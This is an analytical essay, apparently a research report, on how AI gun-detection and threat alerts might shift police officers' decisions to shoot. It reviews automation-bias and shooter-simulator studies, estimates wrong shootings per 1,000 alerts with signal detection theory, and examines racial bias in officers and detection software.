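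Holbrook's method was also better at detecting influence because it recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, whereas Dobos and colleagues could only compare decisions on clips with different labels.

Dobos and colleagues also point out that some cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been warned the labels could be wrong. But Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible, and people still followed its advice, so a general warning can't explain the gap by itself.

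Police officers usually hear an AI threat alert before they see the person, so it doesn't contradict a judgment they have already made. When they arrive, they can look for themselves, as the cadets could. But the object may be visible for less than a second, which gives them little more to go on than Holbrook's students had. A vendor's reviewer, who can enlarge a still image, is better able to disagree with the software.

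### Live fire in dark goggles

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested how much visibility matters. Twelve American military police fired live ammunition at pop-up targets through goggles with three levels of tint. Each round had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, which differed only in camouflage pattern, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds.

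In some rounds, the soldier could press a switch on the rifle to check a target. A headset then answered "friend" or "unknown". One version of this aid recognised every friendly target, and another recognised three of the five and called the other two unknown. Soldiers knew which version they had. Adding up the results for all 12 soldiers gives these totals:

| Friendly targets shot, of 60 | Clear goggles | Dim goggles | Dark goggles |
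|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20 | 22 | 41 |
| Aid that recognised 60 percent of friends | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Aid that recognised every friend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soldiers relied on the aid more when they could see less. They estimated that their eyesight accounted for about 54 percent of the decision with clear goggles and 18 percent with dark ones. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect these estimates. Kogler describes a similar result from an earlier laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students looking for camouflaged soldiers relied too much on an aid even when it was right only 60 percent of the time.

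Even the poorer aid cut the number of friendly targets shot from 83 to 38, although Kogler warned that soldiers who relied on an unreliable aid might shoot more of their own side. This aid called two friendly targets unknown in each round, and no soldier using it shot more than two friendly targets in a round. If the only friendly targets they shot were these unrecognised ones, they shot 38 percent of them with clear goggles, 50 percent with dim ones and 71 percent with dark ones. Without any aid, soldiers shot 33, 37 and 68 percent of friendly targets. The missing "friend" message may have raised the risk a little, but with only 24 unrecognised targets per type of goggles, chance could explain the difference.

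Kogler's aid could give a soldier a reason to hold fire, but it never identified anyone as an enemy. When it failed, the soldier had to decide by eye, as they would without it. A false alarm from a gun detector, by contrast, gives an officer a new reason to shoot. These results therefore support sending officers reliable messages that someone is harmless, such as a cancelled alert, more than they support sending weapon alerts. In this test, soldiers also missed about one enemy in ten with or without the aid, and fired just as quickly.

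### Boxes without a verdict

Software can also draw attention to a person without indicating whether they are a threat. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested this on 40 American soldiers guarding a checkpoint in virtual reality. A figure in uniform walked towards them through a crowd of civilians, and they had to shoot him or let him pass, depending on his camouflage. He was either unmarked, surrounded by a yellow box or softly highlighted in yellow.

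The soldiers' errors depended far more on the camouflage than on the markings, which had no clear effect. Soldiers made mistakes on about 7 percent of trials when the camouflage pattern was purely friendly or purely enemy, and on 50 percent when it was an almost even blend of the two. When they were unsure, they tended to treat the figure as an enemy. With the yellow box, they let the figure come nearly 3 metres closer before deciding than with no marking.

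This null result provides little evidence about alerts that name a weapon, because the box appeared around friends and enemies alike and couldn't help soldiers tell them apart. Each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being highlighted by mistake, and the researchers had told soldiers to ignore these errors. Soldiers who often see false highlights may learn to ignore all highlights. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may have reduced trust in the system.

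### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Both groups identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, a task that involved no shooting. After giving a first answer, each person received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

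In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Both rates are far below those in Holbrook's experiments, but they can't be compared directly with them. Holbrook counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the person's first answer, while these rates appear to include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice. The aircraft task also gave people a guide to the identifying features, so they could check the answer themselves in the easier rounds.

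Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better at judging when to trust advice. That is plausible, but West Point also selects its students, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Members of the public also had good reason to accept help, since they got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. Adjusting for practice scores deals with part of this problem, but the experiment can't show that a training course would make police officers as resistant as the cadets.

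The cadets switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was still being tested (4.6 percent). They switched almost as often for a human adviser (6.1 percent) as for an AI (6.5 percent). If police officers are similar, a message from software could influence them about as much as the same message from a person with the same reputation.

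An alert system's good record can encourage automation bias. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has received 20 correct alerts in a row has had little practice in doubting them, though after 20 false alerts the same officer may dismiss a real gun.

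Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 percent of trials and the public in about 45 percent. This would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but the figures are doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Yet the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 we would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, many of the supposed rejections were trials in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

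### Police officers and their own judgment

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch researchers Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested AI advice on police officers, though not for decisions to shoot. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, but generally kept to their own view when a recommendation went against it. Explaining the AI's reasoning made no difference to their trust.

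This helps when the officer is right and the AI is wrong, but officers with a mistaken suspicion will accept advice that supports it and ignore advice that doesn't. The officers in this experiment could form their own view of the case. An officer driving to a "man with a gun" call doesn't have one yet, so the alert shapes the officer's first impression. If a cancellation comes later, the officer may ignore it because it contradicts that impression.

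Explanations have had disappointing results with former officers too. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a predictive-policing experiment with retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations combining text and pictures raised the retired officers' trust in the AI but didn't improve their decisions. More trust doesn't help if officers trust wrong recommendations as much as right ones. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the goal as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

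### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

Advice can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026) showed this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, using word puzzles with 290 British adults. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a certain theme connected some of them. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, while others worked without one.

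AI recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present. Their decision threshold, measured by the criterion, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone than without AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Another group, which had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, had a threshold close to that of people without AI.

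A police department that looked only at accuracy could miss such a shift. The invented officer described earlier shoots 45 of 50 armed people and 10 of 50 unarmed people, so 85 percent of the officer's decisions are right. If the criterion falls by 0.19 and sensitivity stays the same, the officer shoots 46 or 47 of the armed people and about 13 of the unarmed. Accuracy falls only to about 84 percent, but the officer shoots nearly 30 percent more unarmed people.

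The puzzles are weak evidence of how large any such shift would be in policing, because participants spent about 29 seconds on each puzzle when given a plain recommendation, and nobody's life was at stake.

A simulated infantry task offers some evidence that thresholds also move in decisions to shoot. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, varied how reliably features such as uniforms and behaviour distinguished friends from enemies. Participants became much more reluctant to shoot when friendly figures had uncertain features, and slightly readier to shoot when enemies did. Their ability to tell friends from enemies didn't change in either case. But the uncertainty concerned the figures' appearance and behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a machine's advice.

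### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether police follow a machine's threat alert when deciding whether to shoot. Kogler tested military police with live ammunition, but the aid only identified friends. Selten and colleagues tested police officers with AI advice, but the officers weren't deciding whether to shoot. Taylor tested police officers who were making that decision, but a human dispatcher gave the warning. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests on people with relevant expertise, including police.

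Researchers could fill the gap by adapting Taylor's simulator. One group of officers would hear that a caller had seen a man with a gun, a second would hear that a camera system had detected one, and a third would hear no update. Comparing the first two groups would show whether officers treat software differently from a human witness. Half the officers would then see a phone clearly and half would only glimpse it, to test whether a better view weakens the effect of a false alert.

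Studies would also need to test how officers' experience with alerts affects their decisions. Some officers could first spend several sessions with alerts that were nearly always right, and others with alerts that were mostly wrong. A final session with one false alert and one real gun would show whether the first group shot more unarmed people and whether the second group reacted more slowly to the gun.

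## How far would an AI alert move an officer's decision?

An officer who has received a false AI alert would probably be more likely to shoot an unarmed person who makes a sudden, ambiguous movement. In Taylor's simulator, officers with no update shot the man with the phone 28 percent of the time. After a false alert, the rate might stay at 28 percent, rise to about 36 percent (a low estimate) or rise to 62 percent (a high estimate). The number of people shot depends even more on how often a false alert leads to such a movement, which nobody has measured.

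These estimates combine three kinds of number. A measured number comes directly from an experiment, a derived number is calculated from other numbers, and an assumed number is a guess.

### What an alert should do

As with a dispatcher's report, an officer can reasonably become readier to shoot after an alert. Signal detection theory gives the ideal size of the change. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that leads to the fewest errors is:

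c = ln(chance the person is unarmed / chance the person is armed) / d'

Suppose three in four people in a certain situation are armed. The ratio of unarmed to armed people is 1/3, and its logarithm is −1.10. Dividing that by a d' of 1.8, about the level in Johnson's shooter task, gives a best criterion of −0.61, which favours shooting. If three in four are unarmed, the best criterion is +0.61. An officer with a clearer view has a higher d' and should rely less on the alert, because doubling d' halves the best criterion in both cases.

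The two errors may not be equally bad. Let *K* be the cost of shooting an unarmed person divided by the cost of failing to shoot an armed one. The formula becomes:

c = [ln(chance unarmed / chance armed) + ln(*K*)] / d'

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for any choice between two options, in which the effects of odds and penalties add together. Correll's scoring penalized failing to shoot an armed man twice as heavily as shooting an unarmed one, so *K* was one half. When d' is 1.8, this lowers the ideal criterion by 0.39.

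For real shootings, choosing *K* requires a moral judgment that no experiment can supply. The formula also assumes the officer should shoot every armed person, which would be wrong for a person lawfully carrying a gun.

### When guns are rare

An alert multiplies the odds that a person is armed by *H*/*F*, the share of guns that set off an alert divided by the share of harmless objects that do. The hypothetical camera software described earlier catches 90 percent of guns and flags one harmless object in 1,000, so its alerts multiply the odds by 900. The table shows how that would affect an officer with a d' of 1.8 who considers both errors equally bad.

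| Objects that are guns (assumed) | Alerts that are correct (derived) | Ideal criterion after an alert (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | +1.34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | +0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | −1.23 |

The software is equally good in all three places, but an alert should leave the officer leaning clearly towards shooting only in the last. In the first, the officer should still demand strong evidence after an alert. An officer could justify a neutral criterion there only if they considered missing a gun about 11 times as bad as shooting an unarmed person.

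Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain that the ideal difference between responses with and without an alert, measured as c × d', depends only on the quality of the alert. An accurate alert therefore justifies a large change even where guns are rare. But where guns are rare, the officer should start with a very strict threshold for shooting, and an officer who hears only "man with a gun" over the radio may not start with one.

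The strictest criterion in the table, +1.34, would be hard for any police department to accept, because the officer would shoot about 1 percent of unarmed people but only a third of armed ones. The criterion is so extreme because the formula assumes the officer must decide from one glimpse. A real officer can often get behind a car and look again, which raises d' and reduces both kinds of error.

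### How far people actually move

People usually adjust their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which Meyer and Kuchar call "sluggish beta". We can measure this from each group's average error rates in the experiments by Johnson and colleagues. In those experiments, 75 percent of the men were armed when there was a warning and 25 percent when there was none, so an ideal participant would have responded very differently on the two kinds of trial.

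| Group | Criterion without a weapon warning | Criterion with one | Actual fall | Ideal fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students and officers | +0.14 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Study 3, officers | +0.22 | −0.14 | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| Study 3, students | +0.23 | −0.17 | 0.39 | 1.59 |

All of these figures are derived. In Study 1, participants told armed from unarmed men about equally well with or without the warning (d' was about 1.8 in both cases). The warning shifted their threshold for deciding to shoot by only 18 percent of the ideal amount. They responded as though the odds of a gun were 1.5 times as high with a warning as without one, when the odds were actually nine times as high. The officers in Study 3 shifted their threshold by 30 percent of the ideal amount.

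Participants also adjusted too little when the rewards changed. In Study 2, Johnson and colleagues made pictures of guns worth five times as many points as pictures of harmless objects in one block, and reversed the values in the other. The students' criterion differed by 0.59 between the blocks, about a fifth of the ideal difference of 2.88.

People can adjust much further under easier conditions. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked participants which of two squares contained more dots. When participants were told beforehand that one side was three times more likely to have more dots, their median criterion shifted 0.55 to 0.58 from neutral, compared with an ideal shift of 0.76 to 0.79. When one side was worth three times as many points, they shifted their criterion only about a third of the ideal distance.

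Unlike Johnson's task, the dot task had no tight time limit, and its message gave exact odds. Either difference might explain why people adjusted more in the dot task. If the exact odds were the reason, officers who knew how reliable an alert was would respond more strongly to a reliable one, and perhaps more weakly to an unreliable one.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated that someone who trusts a weak alert too little loses almost nothing, while someone who trusts it too much can do worse than they would with no alert. When the alert is accurate, trusting it too little is the worse mistake.

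### A low case, a high case and no effect

For the low case, we can use a fall of 0.22 in the criterion. This is the pooled figure from Study 1, and comparing the Study 3 students after a warning with the same students in a block without any messages gives the same result. Benk and Miller found similar falls of 0.19 to 0.34 in their word puzzles. When people were given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, their criterion also fell between the training and test phases, so a short experiment might underestimate the effect of regular use. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but the AI shifted their criterion no less than other people's.

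The high case comes from Taylor's dispatch experiment, where mistaken shootings rose from 28 to 62 percent. If the officers' ability to tell a phone from a gun didn't change, that rise equals a fall of 0.89 in the criterion. With about 50 officers in each group, sampling error alone means the fall could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.4.

We can't check whether the officers' sensitivity (d') changed, because every officer shot the man with the gun. The usual correction for perfect scores would count both groups as having shot 99 percent of armed men. Their criterion would then appear to have fallen by only 0.44 and their d' by 0.89, but that result would come almost entirely from the correction. The chance that the man holding the phone is shot rises to 62 percent whether the officers' sensitivity or their criterion changed.

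A change of 0.89 can also be a reasonable response to a good message. Assuming d' was 2, the officers acted as though the dispatcher's sentence raised the odds of a gun about sixfold, and a careful witness could easily provide evidence that strong.

In the third case, the alert has no effect, as with the Australian cadets who saw AI labels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Police officers deciding whether to shoot are also working in their own field, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect.

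But Taylor's officers were doing their own job too, and they responded more strongly than anyone in Johnson's experiments. Checking an alert can also be dangerous, because an officer may have to walk towards a possible gunman to find out that it is false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

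The high case therefore best fits a radio report of a gun with no other details, and the low case best fits officers who have often seen alerts proved wrong. An alert having no effect is most plausible when the officer has a clear view and time to use it.

### Following 1,000 alerts

Suppose police respond to 1,000 alerts after human reviewers have removed most of the false ones. With the invented software and reviewers described earlier, 47 percent of those alerts, or about 470, are correct.

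| Step | Value | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that bring police | 1,000 | Assumed |
| False alerts among them | 530 | Derived from assumed accuracy |
| False alerts that lead to an ambiguous movement | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | Assumed |
| Chance of a wrong shot, no effect | 28% | Measured by Taylor without an update |
| Chance of a wrong shot, low case | 36% | Derived from a fall of 0.22 |
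| Chance of a wrong shot, high case | 62% | Measured by Taylor after a false gun report |

Here, an ambiguous movement is one as hard to judge as the movement in Taylor's video. Another simulator study, *A Reasonable Officer*, gives a similar starting figure. In its scenario, 25 of 122 participants, or 20 percent, shot a bystander who said they were recording while quickly pointing a phone at the participant. Starting from 20 percent would make the low case about 27 percent and the high case about 52 percent.

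Multiplying the steps gives the expected number of unarmed people whom officers would shoot at per 1,000 alerts:

| False alerts that lead to an ambiguous movement | No effect | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

In the middle row, officers would shoot at one unarmed person for every 3,000 to 7,000 alerts.

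Chicago's gunshot alerts suggest a rough upper limit on how often alerts from that kind of system lead to an ambiguous movement. Over 17 months, about 45,600 alerts did not lead to a report of a probable gun crime. If one in 1,000 of these had led to an ambiguous movement, we would expect officers to have shot at between 13 and 28 unarmed people. That many shootings would be hard to overlook, so the true share was probably lower than one in 1,000.

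But the share of alerts that lead to an ambiguous movement could be much higher for camera alerts. A camera alert usually concerns a particular person whom officers will try to find, while only about 2 percent of Chicago's gunshot alerts could be matched to a recorded stop. If one gunshot alert in 10,000 led to an ambiguous movement, and all of these movements happened during recorded stops, they would occur in about one in 200 of those stops. If about one in 200 camera alerts led to such a movement, camera alerts would fall near the bottom of the table.

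### Two kinds of harm

The "no effect" column isn't zero because even without changing the officer's threshold, a false alert can cause harm by sending armed police to someone they would otherwise never have met. We can call this the encounter harm. The threshold harm is the additional risk from the officer arriving more ready to shoot.

In the middle row of the table, the encounter harm is 0.15 shootings per 1,000 alerts. The threshold harm adds 0.04 in the low case and 0.18 in the high case. Even if officers could completely disregard the alert once they arrived, between 45 and 78 percent of the expected shootings would remain.

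How an alert adds to harm depends on its type. If a neighbour has already reported a burglary and the dispatch software adds a warning about the address, police were going there anyway, so the only harm the warning adds is to lower the officers' threshold for shooting. A false camera alert about a student waiting for a ride causes the whole encounter.

The two harms can be hard to separate. In the Chicago fireworks case, an officer answering a gunshot alert fired towards an unarmed boy. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024) reports that the officer had heard a loud bang while getting out of the car. The alert led to the encounter, but we can't tell whether it also lowered the officer's threshold for shooting.

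Police encounters can also cause harm that doesn't depend on how an officer judges an object. Swatting, or making hoax emergency calls to bring armed police to a place, offers some examples. Riedman's *What is swatting and is it getting worse?* reports that officers in Massachusetts and Colorado accidentally fired their guns inside occupied schools while responding to hoaxes. In Michigan, officers rammed a school's front door with a police car because the doors were locked, although nobody inside knew about the hoax.

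The K-12 School Shooting Database recorded 853 swatting incidents at US schools from January 2023 to June 2024, according to PolitiFact. If both accidental shots happened during those incidents, the rate of accidental shots was about 2.3 per 1,000 false reports, higher than most of the figures in the table. This rate is probably too high for most AI alerts, because a hoax about a mass shooting draws far more officers than a report of one person with a gun. Still, the 1,000-alert calculation leaves out accidental shots and car crashes, which could both be important.

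An alert can also make an ambiguous movement more likely. If police cars arrive at speed and officers get out with guns drawn, a frightened person may run or grab at a pocket. The calculation treats the share of alerts that lead to such a movement as fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

### What correct alerts could prevent

A correct alert can stop an officer from overlooking a gun. Among the officers in Johnson's Study 3, a correct warning reduced the share of armed men they failed to shoot by 10.5 percentage points compared with trials that had no weapon warning, while a false warning raised the share of unarmed men they shot by 8.4 points over the same baseline.

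By these figures, the balance between missed guns prevented and extra unarmed people shot depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 alerts are correct. If armed and unarmed people were equally likely to force the officer into a split-second decision, a set of 470 correct alerts and 530 false ones would prevent about 1.1 missed guns for each extra unarmed person shot. If only 8 percent of alerts were correct, they would prevent about 0.1. Armed people may force such decisions more often, which would improve both ratios.

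This comparison covers only the change in threshold. It leaves out the encounter harm and the benefit of sending police to an armed person whom nobody else had noticed. Stopping one attack a few minutes earlier could save more lives than would be lost to all the wrong shots in the table. We can't include this benefit without knowing how often alerts bring police to an attack sooner than a phone call would.

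A warning may also help officers protect themselves. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 ms to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 ms to fire back. In Johnson's Study 3, officers correctly shot armed men about 18 ms sooner after a warning, which is nearly the whole 20 ms difference. But firing at the same moment as an attacker gives an officer little protection. An officer who uses the warning to stop farther away and get behind cover gains much more than 18 ms and has longer to see whether the person is holding a phone.

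A correct message that a person is unarmed could also prevent mistaken shots. In Taylor's experiment, the drop from 28 to 6 percent after the report of a phone equals a rise of 0.97 in the criterion, slightly more than the fall after the false gun report. In the middle row of the table, a correct "no weapon" message would reduce the expected number of wrong shootings to about 0.03 per 1,000 alerts, a tenth of the number in the high case. But a wrong message could slow an officer's response to a real gun.

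### What would change the estimate most

The share of false alerts that lead to an ambiguous movement is by far the largest uncertainty. Its values in the table span a factor of 100, while the low and high cases differ by less than a factor of two. The plausible starting figures, 20 and 28 percent, are even closer together.

Police departments could measure this share from body-camera video. For every response to an alert, reviewers would record whether officers met anyone, whether they drew their guns, and whether the person made a movement that could have looked like drawing a weapon. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the alert was correct, because that could influence how they judged a movement. If the share is one in 1,000, even 3,000 false alerts would produce only about three such movements, so departments would have to combine their records. They could also review similar calls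 without an alert to see whether alerts make these movements more common.

To measure the change in threshold, researchers could extend the simulator experiment proposed earlier by telling some officers that such alerts are right one time in ten and others nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues used a similar approach in their aircraft task, where the adviser expressed either high or low confidence. Some of the guns would need to be hard to see, so that officers sometimes failed to shoot an armed person. Researchers could then tell whether an alert changed the officers' criterion or their sensitivity.

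The experiment would have to be large to detect a small effect. If each officer watched one video of an unarmed person, about 30 officers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 28 to 62 percent. Detecting a rise from 28 to only 36 percent would take about 530 per group. Pleskac and colleagues tested 659 officers in Milwaukee, so a study on this scale is possible, especially if each officer watches several videos.

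If officers responded equally strongly to both kinds of alert, better software would reduce the number of false alarms but not the danger each one posed to the person the police came to find.

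## Would AI alerts increase or reduce racial bias?

AI threat alerts could increase or reduce racial bias in police shootings, but nobody has measured which. In one simulated shooting task, students shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, but the gap disappeared when the students learned each man's race beforehand. An alert system that is wrong more often about one group could bring the gap back, because officers would shoot more unarmed people from that group even if they responded to every alert in the same way.

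### Bias without AI

*When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot* (Singh, Axt and colleagues, 2020) cites Justice Department data suggesting that US police killed about five times as many Black suspects per head as White suspects from 1978 to 2001. Part of that difference could come from how often police confront people of each race. Experiments can isolate the decision to fire by showing each participant as many Black men as White men.

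In the original shooter task by Correll and colleagues, civilians had a lower threshold for shooting Black men than White men. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, and they shot armed Black men more often and more quickly than armed White men.

Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 118 students in their Study 3. With no messages, the students shot 23.1 percent of unarmed Black men and 18.3 percent of unarmed White men. They failed to shoot 24.4 percent of armed Black men and 26.3 percent of armed White men. We calculate from these rates that their criterion was about 0.11 lower for Black men. A warning that a man was armed lowered their criterion by 0.22, about twice the difference between Black and White men.

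Police officers in shooter tasks often show racial bias in their speed but not in their errors. Correll's team found that officers shot armed Black targets faster than armed White targets, but their threshold for deciding to shoot was about the same for both races. The difference in speed was largest among officers from high-crime cities with large minority populations, and these officers also showed no racial difference in threshold.

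In the study by Johnson and colleagues, officers shot unarmed Black men 1.8 percentage points more often than unarmed White men, a difference that could be due to chance. Results from the diffusion model suggested that officers started slightly closer to deciding to shoot when the man was Black, but gathered enough evidence before responding to avoid most of the resulting errors. Johnson and colleagues expect a stronger initial bias and greater time pressure to affect officers' decisions.

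Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians with pictures of Arab and White men. Both groups shot armed Arab men faster, and with fewer errors, than armed White men. They did not shoot unarmed Arab men significantly more or less often than unarmed White men. The criterion, or threshold for deciding to shoot, was 0.07 lower for Arab men among officers and 0.06 lower among civilians. These gaps are small, but they were spread across the officers rather than coming from a few extreme individuals.

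### Two simulators, opposite results

James and colleagues tested 80 patrol officers in Spokane, Washington, and found a bias in favour of Black suspects. Officers took an average of 1.32 seconds to shoot armed Black suspects and 1.09 seconds to shoot armed White ones. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 trials (1 percent) and unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 (14 percent). James and colleagues put the gap between these two error rates at a little over threefold, but their counts give a rate about 19 times lower for Black suspects. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 3.1, so they may have reported the logarithm by mistake.

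In a separate test of how quickly people pair faces with objects, 96 percent of the officers associated Black faces with weapons. Their scores didn't predict whom they shot. James and colleagues think the officers hesitated because they feared the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person.

Differences between the videos might also explain the gap. James and colleagues matched the suspects' language, distance and movements, but used different actors and didn't match clothing or video length exactly. Each officer saw at most seven videos of unarmed White suspects and five of unarmed Black suspects. If a White actor in one or two videos pulled out his wallet in an especially alarming way, that could account for much of the gap. The researchers checked whether errors clustered among particular officers, but otherwise treated every trial as independent.

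Pleskac and colleagues found the opposite bias in their simulator study of 659 Milwaukee officers. The officers mistakenly shot more unarmed Black suspects than White ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic, such as a shoplifter who apologises and offers to put the food back. The difference arose from how officers accumulated evidence once the object was visible, not from an initial bias towards shooting.

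In *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues report that officers who shot at unarmed, non-antagonistic suspects fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at White ones. Officers were no more likely to take hold of their guns when the suspect was Black. The team hadn't expected the racial difference in errors, so it simulated 100 repeats of the experiment, and the difference appeared in 81 of them. The simulations assumed that the original estimate was about right, so they can't rule out a fluke.

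The actors are a problem in this study too. The non-antagonistic version of each of the eight scenarios had one Black actor and one White actor, so the main result comes from comparing eight performances by Black actors with eight by White actors. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that the suspects' behaviour in particular scenarios may partly explain the racial difference. Their study still deserves more weight than the Spokane one because they tested eight times as many officers and their analysis allowed for differences between scenarios and actors.

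The Milwaukee study also revived a dispute about earlier work by two of its authors, David Johnson and Joseph Cesario. In 2019 they and several colleagues reported "no evidence of anti-Black or anti-Hispanic disparities across shootings", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020). They used the race of the officers in about 900 fatal shootings to predict the race of the people killed. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020) described a critique by two of its political scientists, Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo. The basic problem is that a list of shootings can't show how likely officers are to shoot people of each race, because it leaves out encounters that ended without a shot.

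Retraction Watch reported that Johnson and Cesario's team corrected the paper but stood by its findings, then asked the journal to retract it in July 2020. The researchers said that the paper's language had led people to misinterpret the findings, according to MSUToday's *The truth behind racial disparities in fatal police shootings* (2019), a university news page updated after the request. They denied giving in to public pressure or objecting to the politics of people who cited the paper.

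The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised a further objection in *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, a Replication Index blog post written with ChatGPT. The team had collected the Milwaukee simulator data in 2017, two years before claiming to have found no disparities, and Schimmack says that neither the 2019 papers nor the 2025 one mentions the conflict. The team's 2020 statements came too early to answer this. The complaint about openness is fair, but the simulator data alone don't refute the 2019 claim, because they concern mistakes by one city's officers, while the 2019 paper concerned deaths across the country. Schimmack puts the racial difference at about 1.5 times as many mistaken shootings, with a margin of error from roughly 1.0 to 2.0.

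### Does the software make more false alarms about some people?

Skin colour can affect the results of gun-detection software even if nobody labelled the training pictures by race. Developers don't choose every pattern the software learns, and a picture of a held gun also contains a hand. Vendors argue that gun detection can't be racially biased because the software looks for objects and ignores the person. Maryland's Inspector General for Education used similar reasoning in the Kenwood case. Kayser-Bril, in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, calls a similar claim by the video-analysis company BriefCam a common misconception.

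In April 2020, the research group AlgorithmWatch showed that Google Vision, a general image-labelling service, labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" in a light-skinned one. The labels also changed sharply when someone added an overlay to the same picture, so the object's shape can't have been the only cause. *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports Google's reply that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and had adjusted its confidence scores. The example shows that looking for objects doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though one thermometer and a six-year-old service can't show how today's gun detectors behave.

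In *Avoiding Deep Learning AI Bias Part 2*, ZeroEyes reports an audit of its own gun detector. Its staff examined 29,817 false-alarm images from 11 shops, schools and other buildings. The images showed 278,695 people, and the software had mistaken 183 of them for guns. ZeroEyes concluded that skin tone made no statistically significant difference.

It's good that a vendor looked at this question, but the published account doesn't support much of a conclusion. It gives no error rate for any skin tone. It also seems to count cases in which the software mistook a person for a gun, whereas the alerts that have sent police to schools usually involved an object in someone's hand. The company also mislabels its headline figure. It says that people made up 0.0656 percent of the false alarms, but that is 183 divided by the number of people in the images. If each image contained one false alarm, the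 share would be about 0.6 percent.

The sample could also be too small to reveal a real difference. Suppose half of the people in the images had darker skin, and the software was 30 percent more likely to mistake them for guns. We would expect about 103 of the 183 errors to involve darker-skinned people and 80 to involve lighter-skinned people, a split that could easily happen by chance.

Independent researchers have tested a different task, finding people in pictures. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that software detected pedestrians with darker skin less accurately than those with lighter skin. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. Tests using *FACET* (2023), a collection of labelled images, gave similar results, with the lowest detection rates for the darkest skin tones.

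It isn't clear what this means for gun alerts. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert's software looks for people and the objects around them. If such software fails to detect a dark-skinned person, it might also miss the phone in that person's hand and so raise fewer false alarms. But it could also miss a real gun and fail to warn the people nearby.

Posture could matter as much as skin tone. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) proposes that the software consider the person's posture as well as the object's appearance. In one example, this stopped the software from mistaking a student's book for a gun. But the position of a hand contributed to the false alarm at Kenwood, so software that relies more on posture could correct some errors and introduce others.

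No public audit appears to report a commercial gun detector's false-alarm rates by skin tone. The first route to unequal alerts is plausible, but the size of any disparity and which group would get more false alarms are unknown.

### Where the cameras and records are

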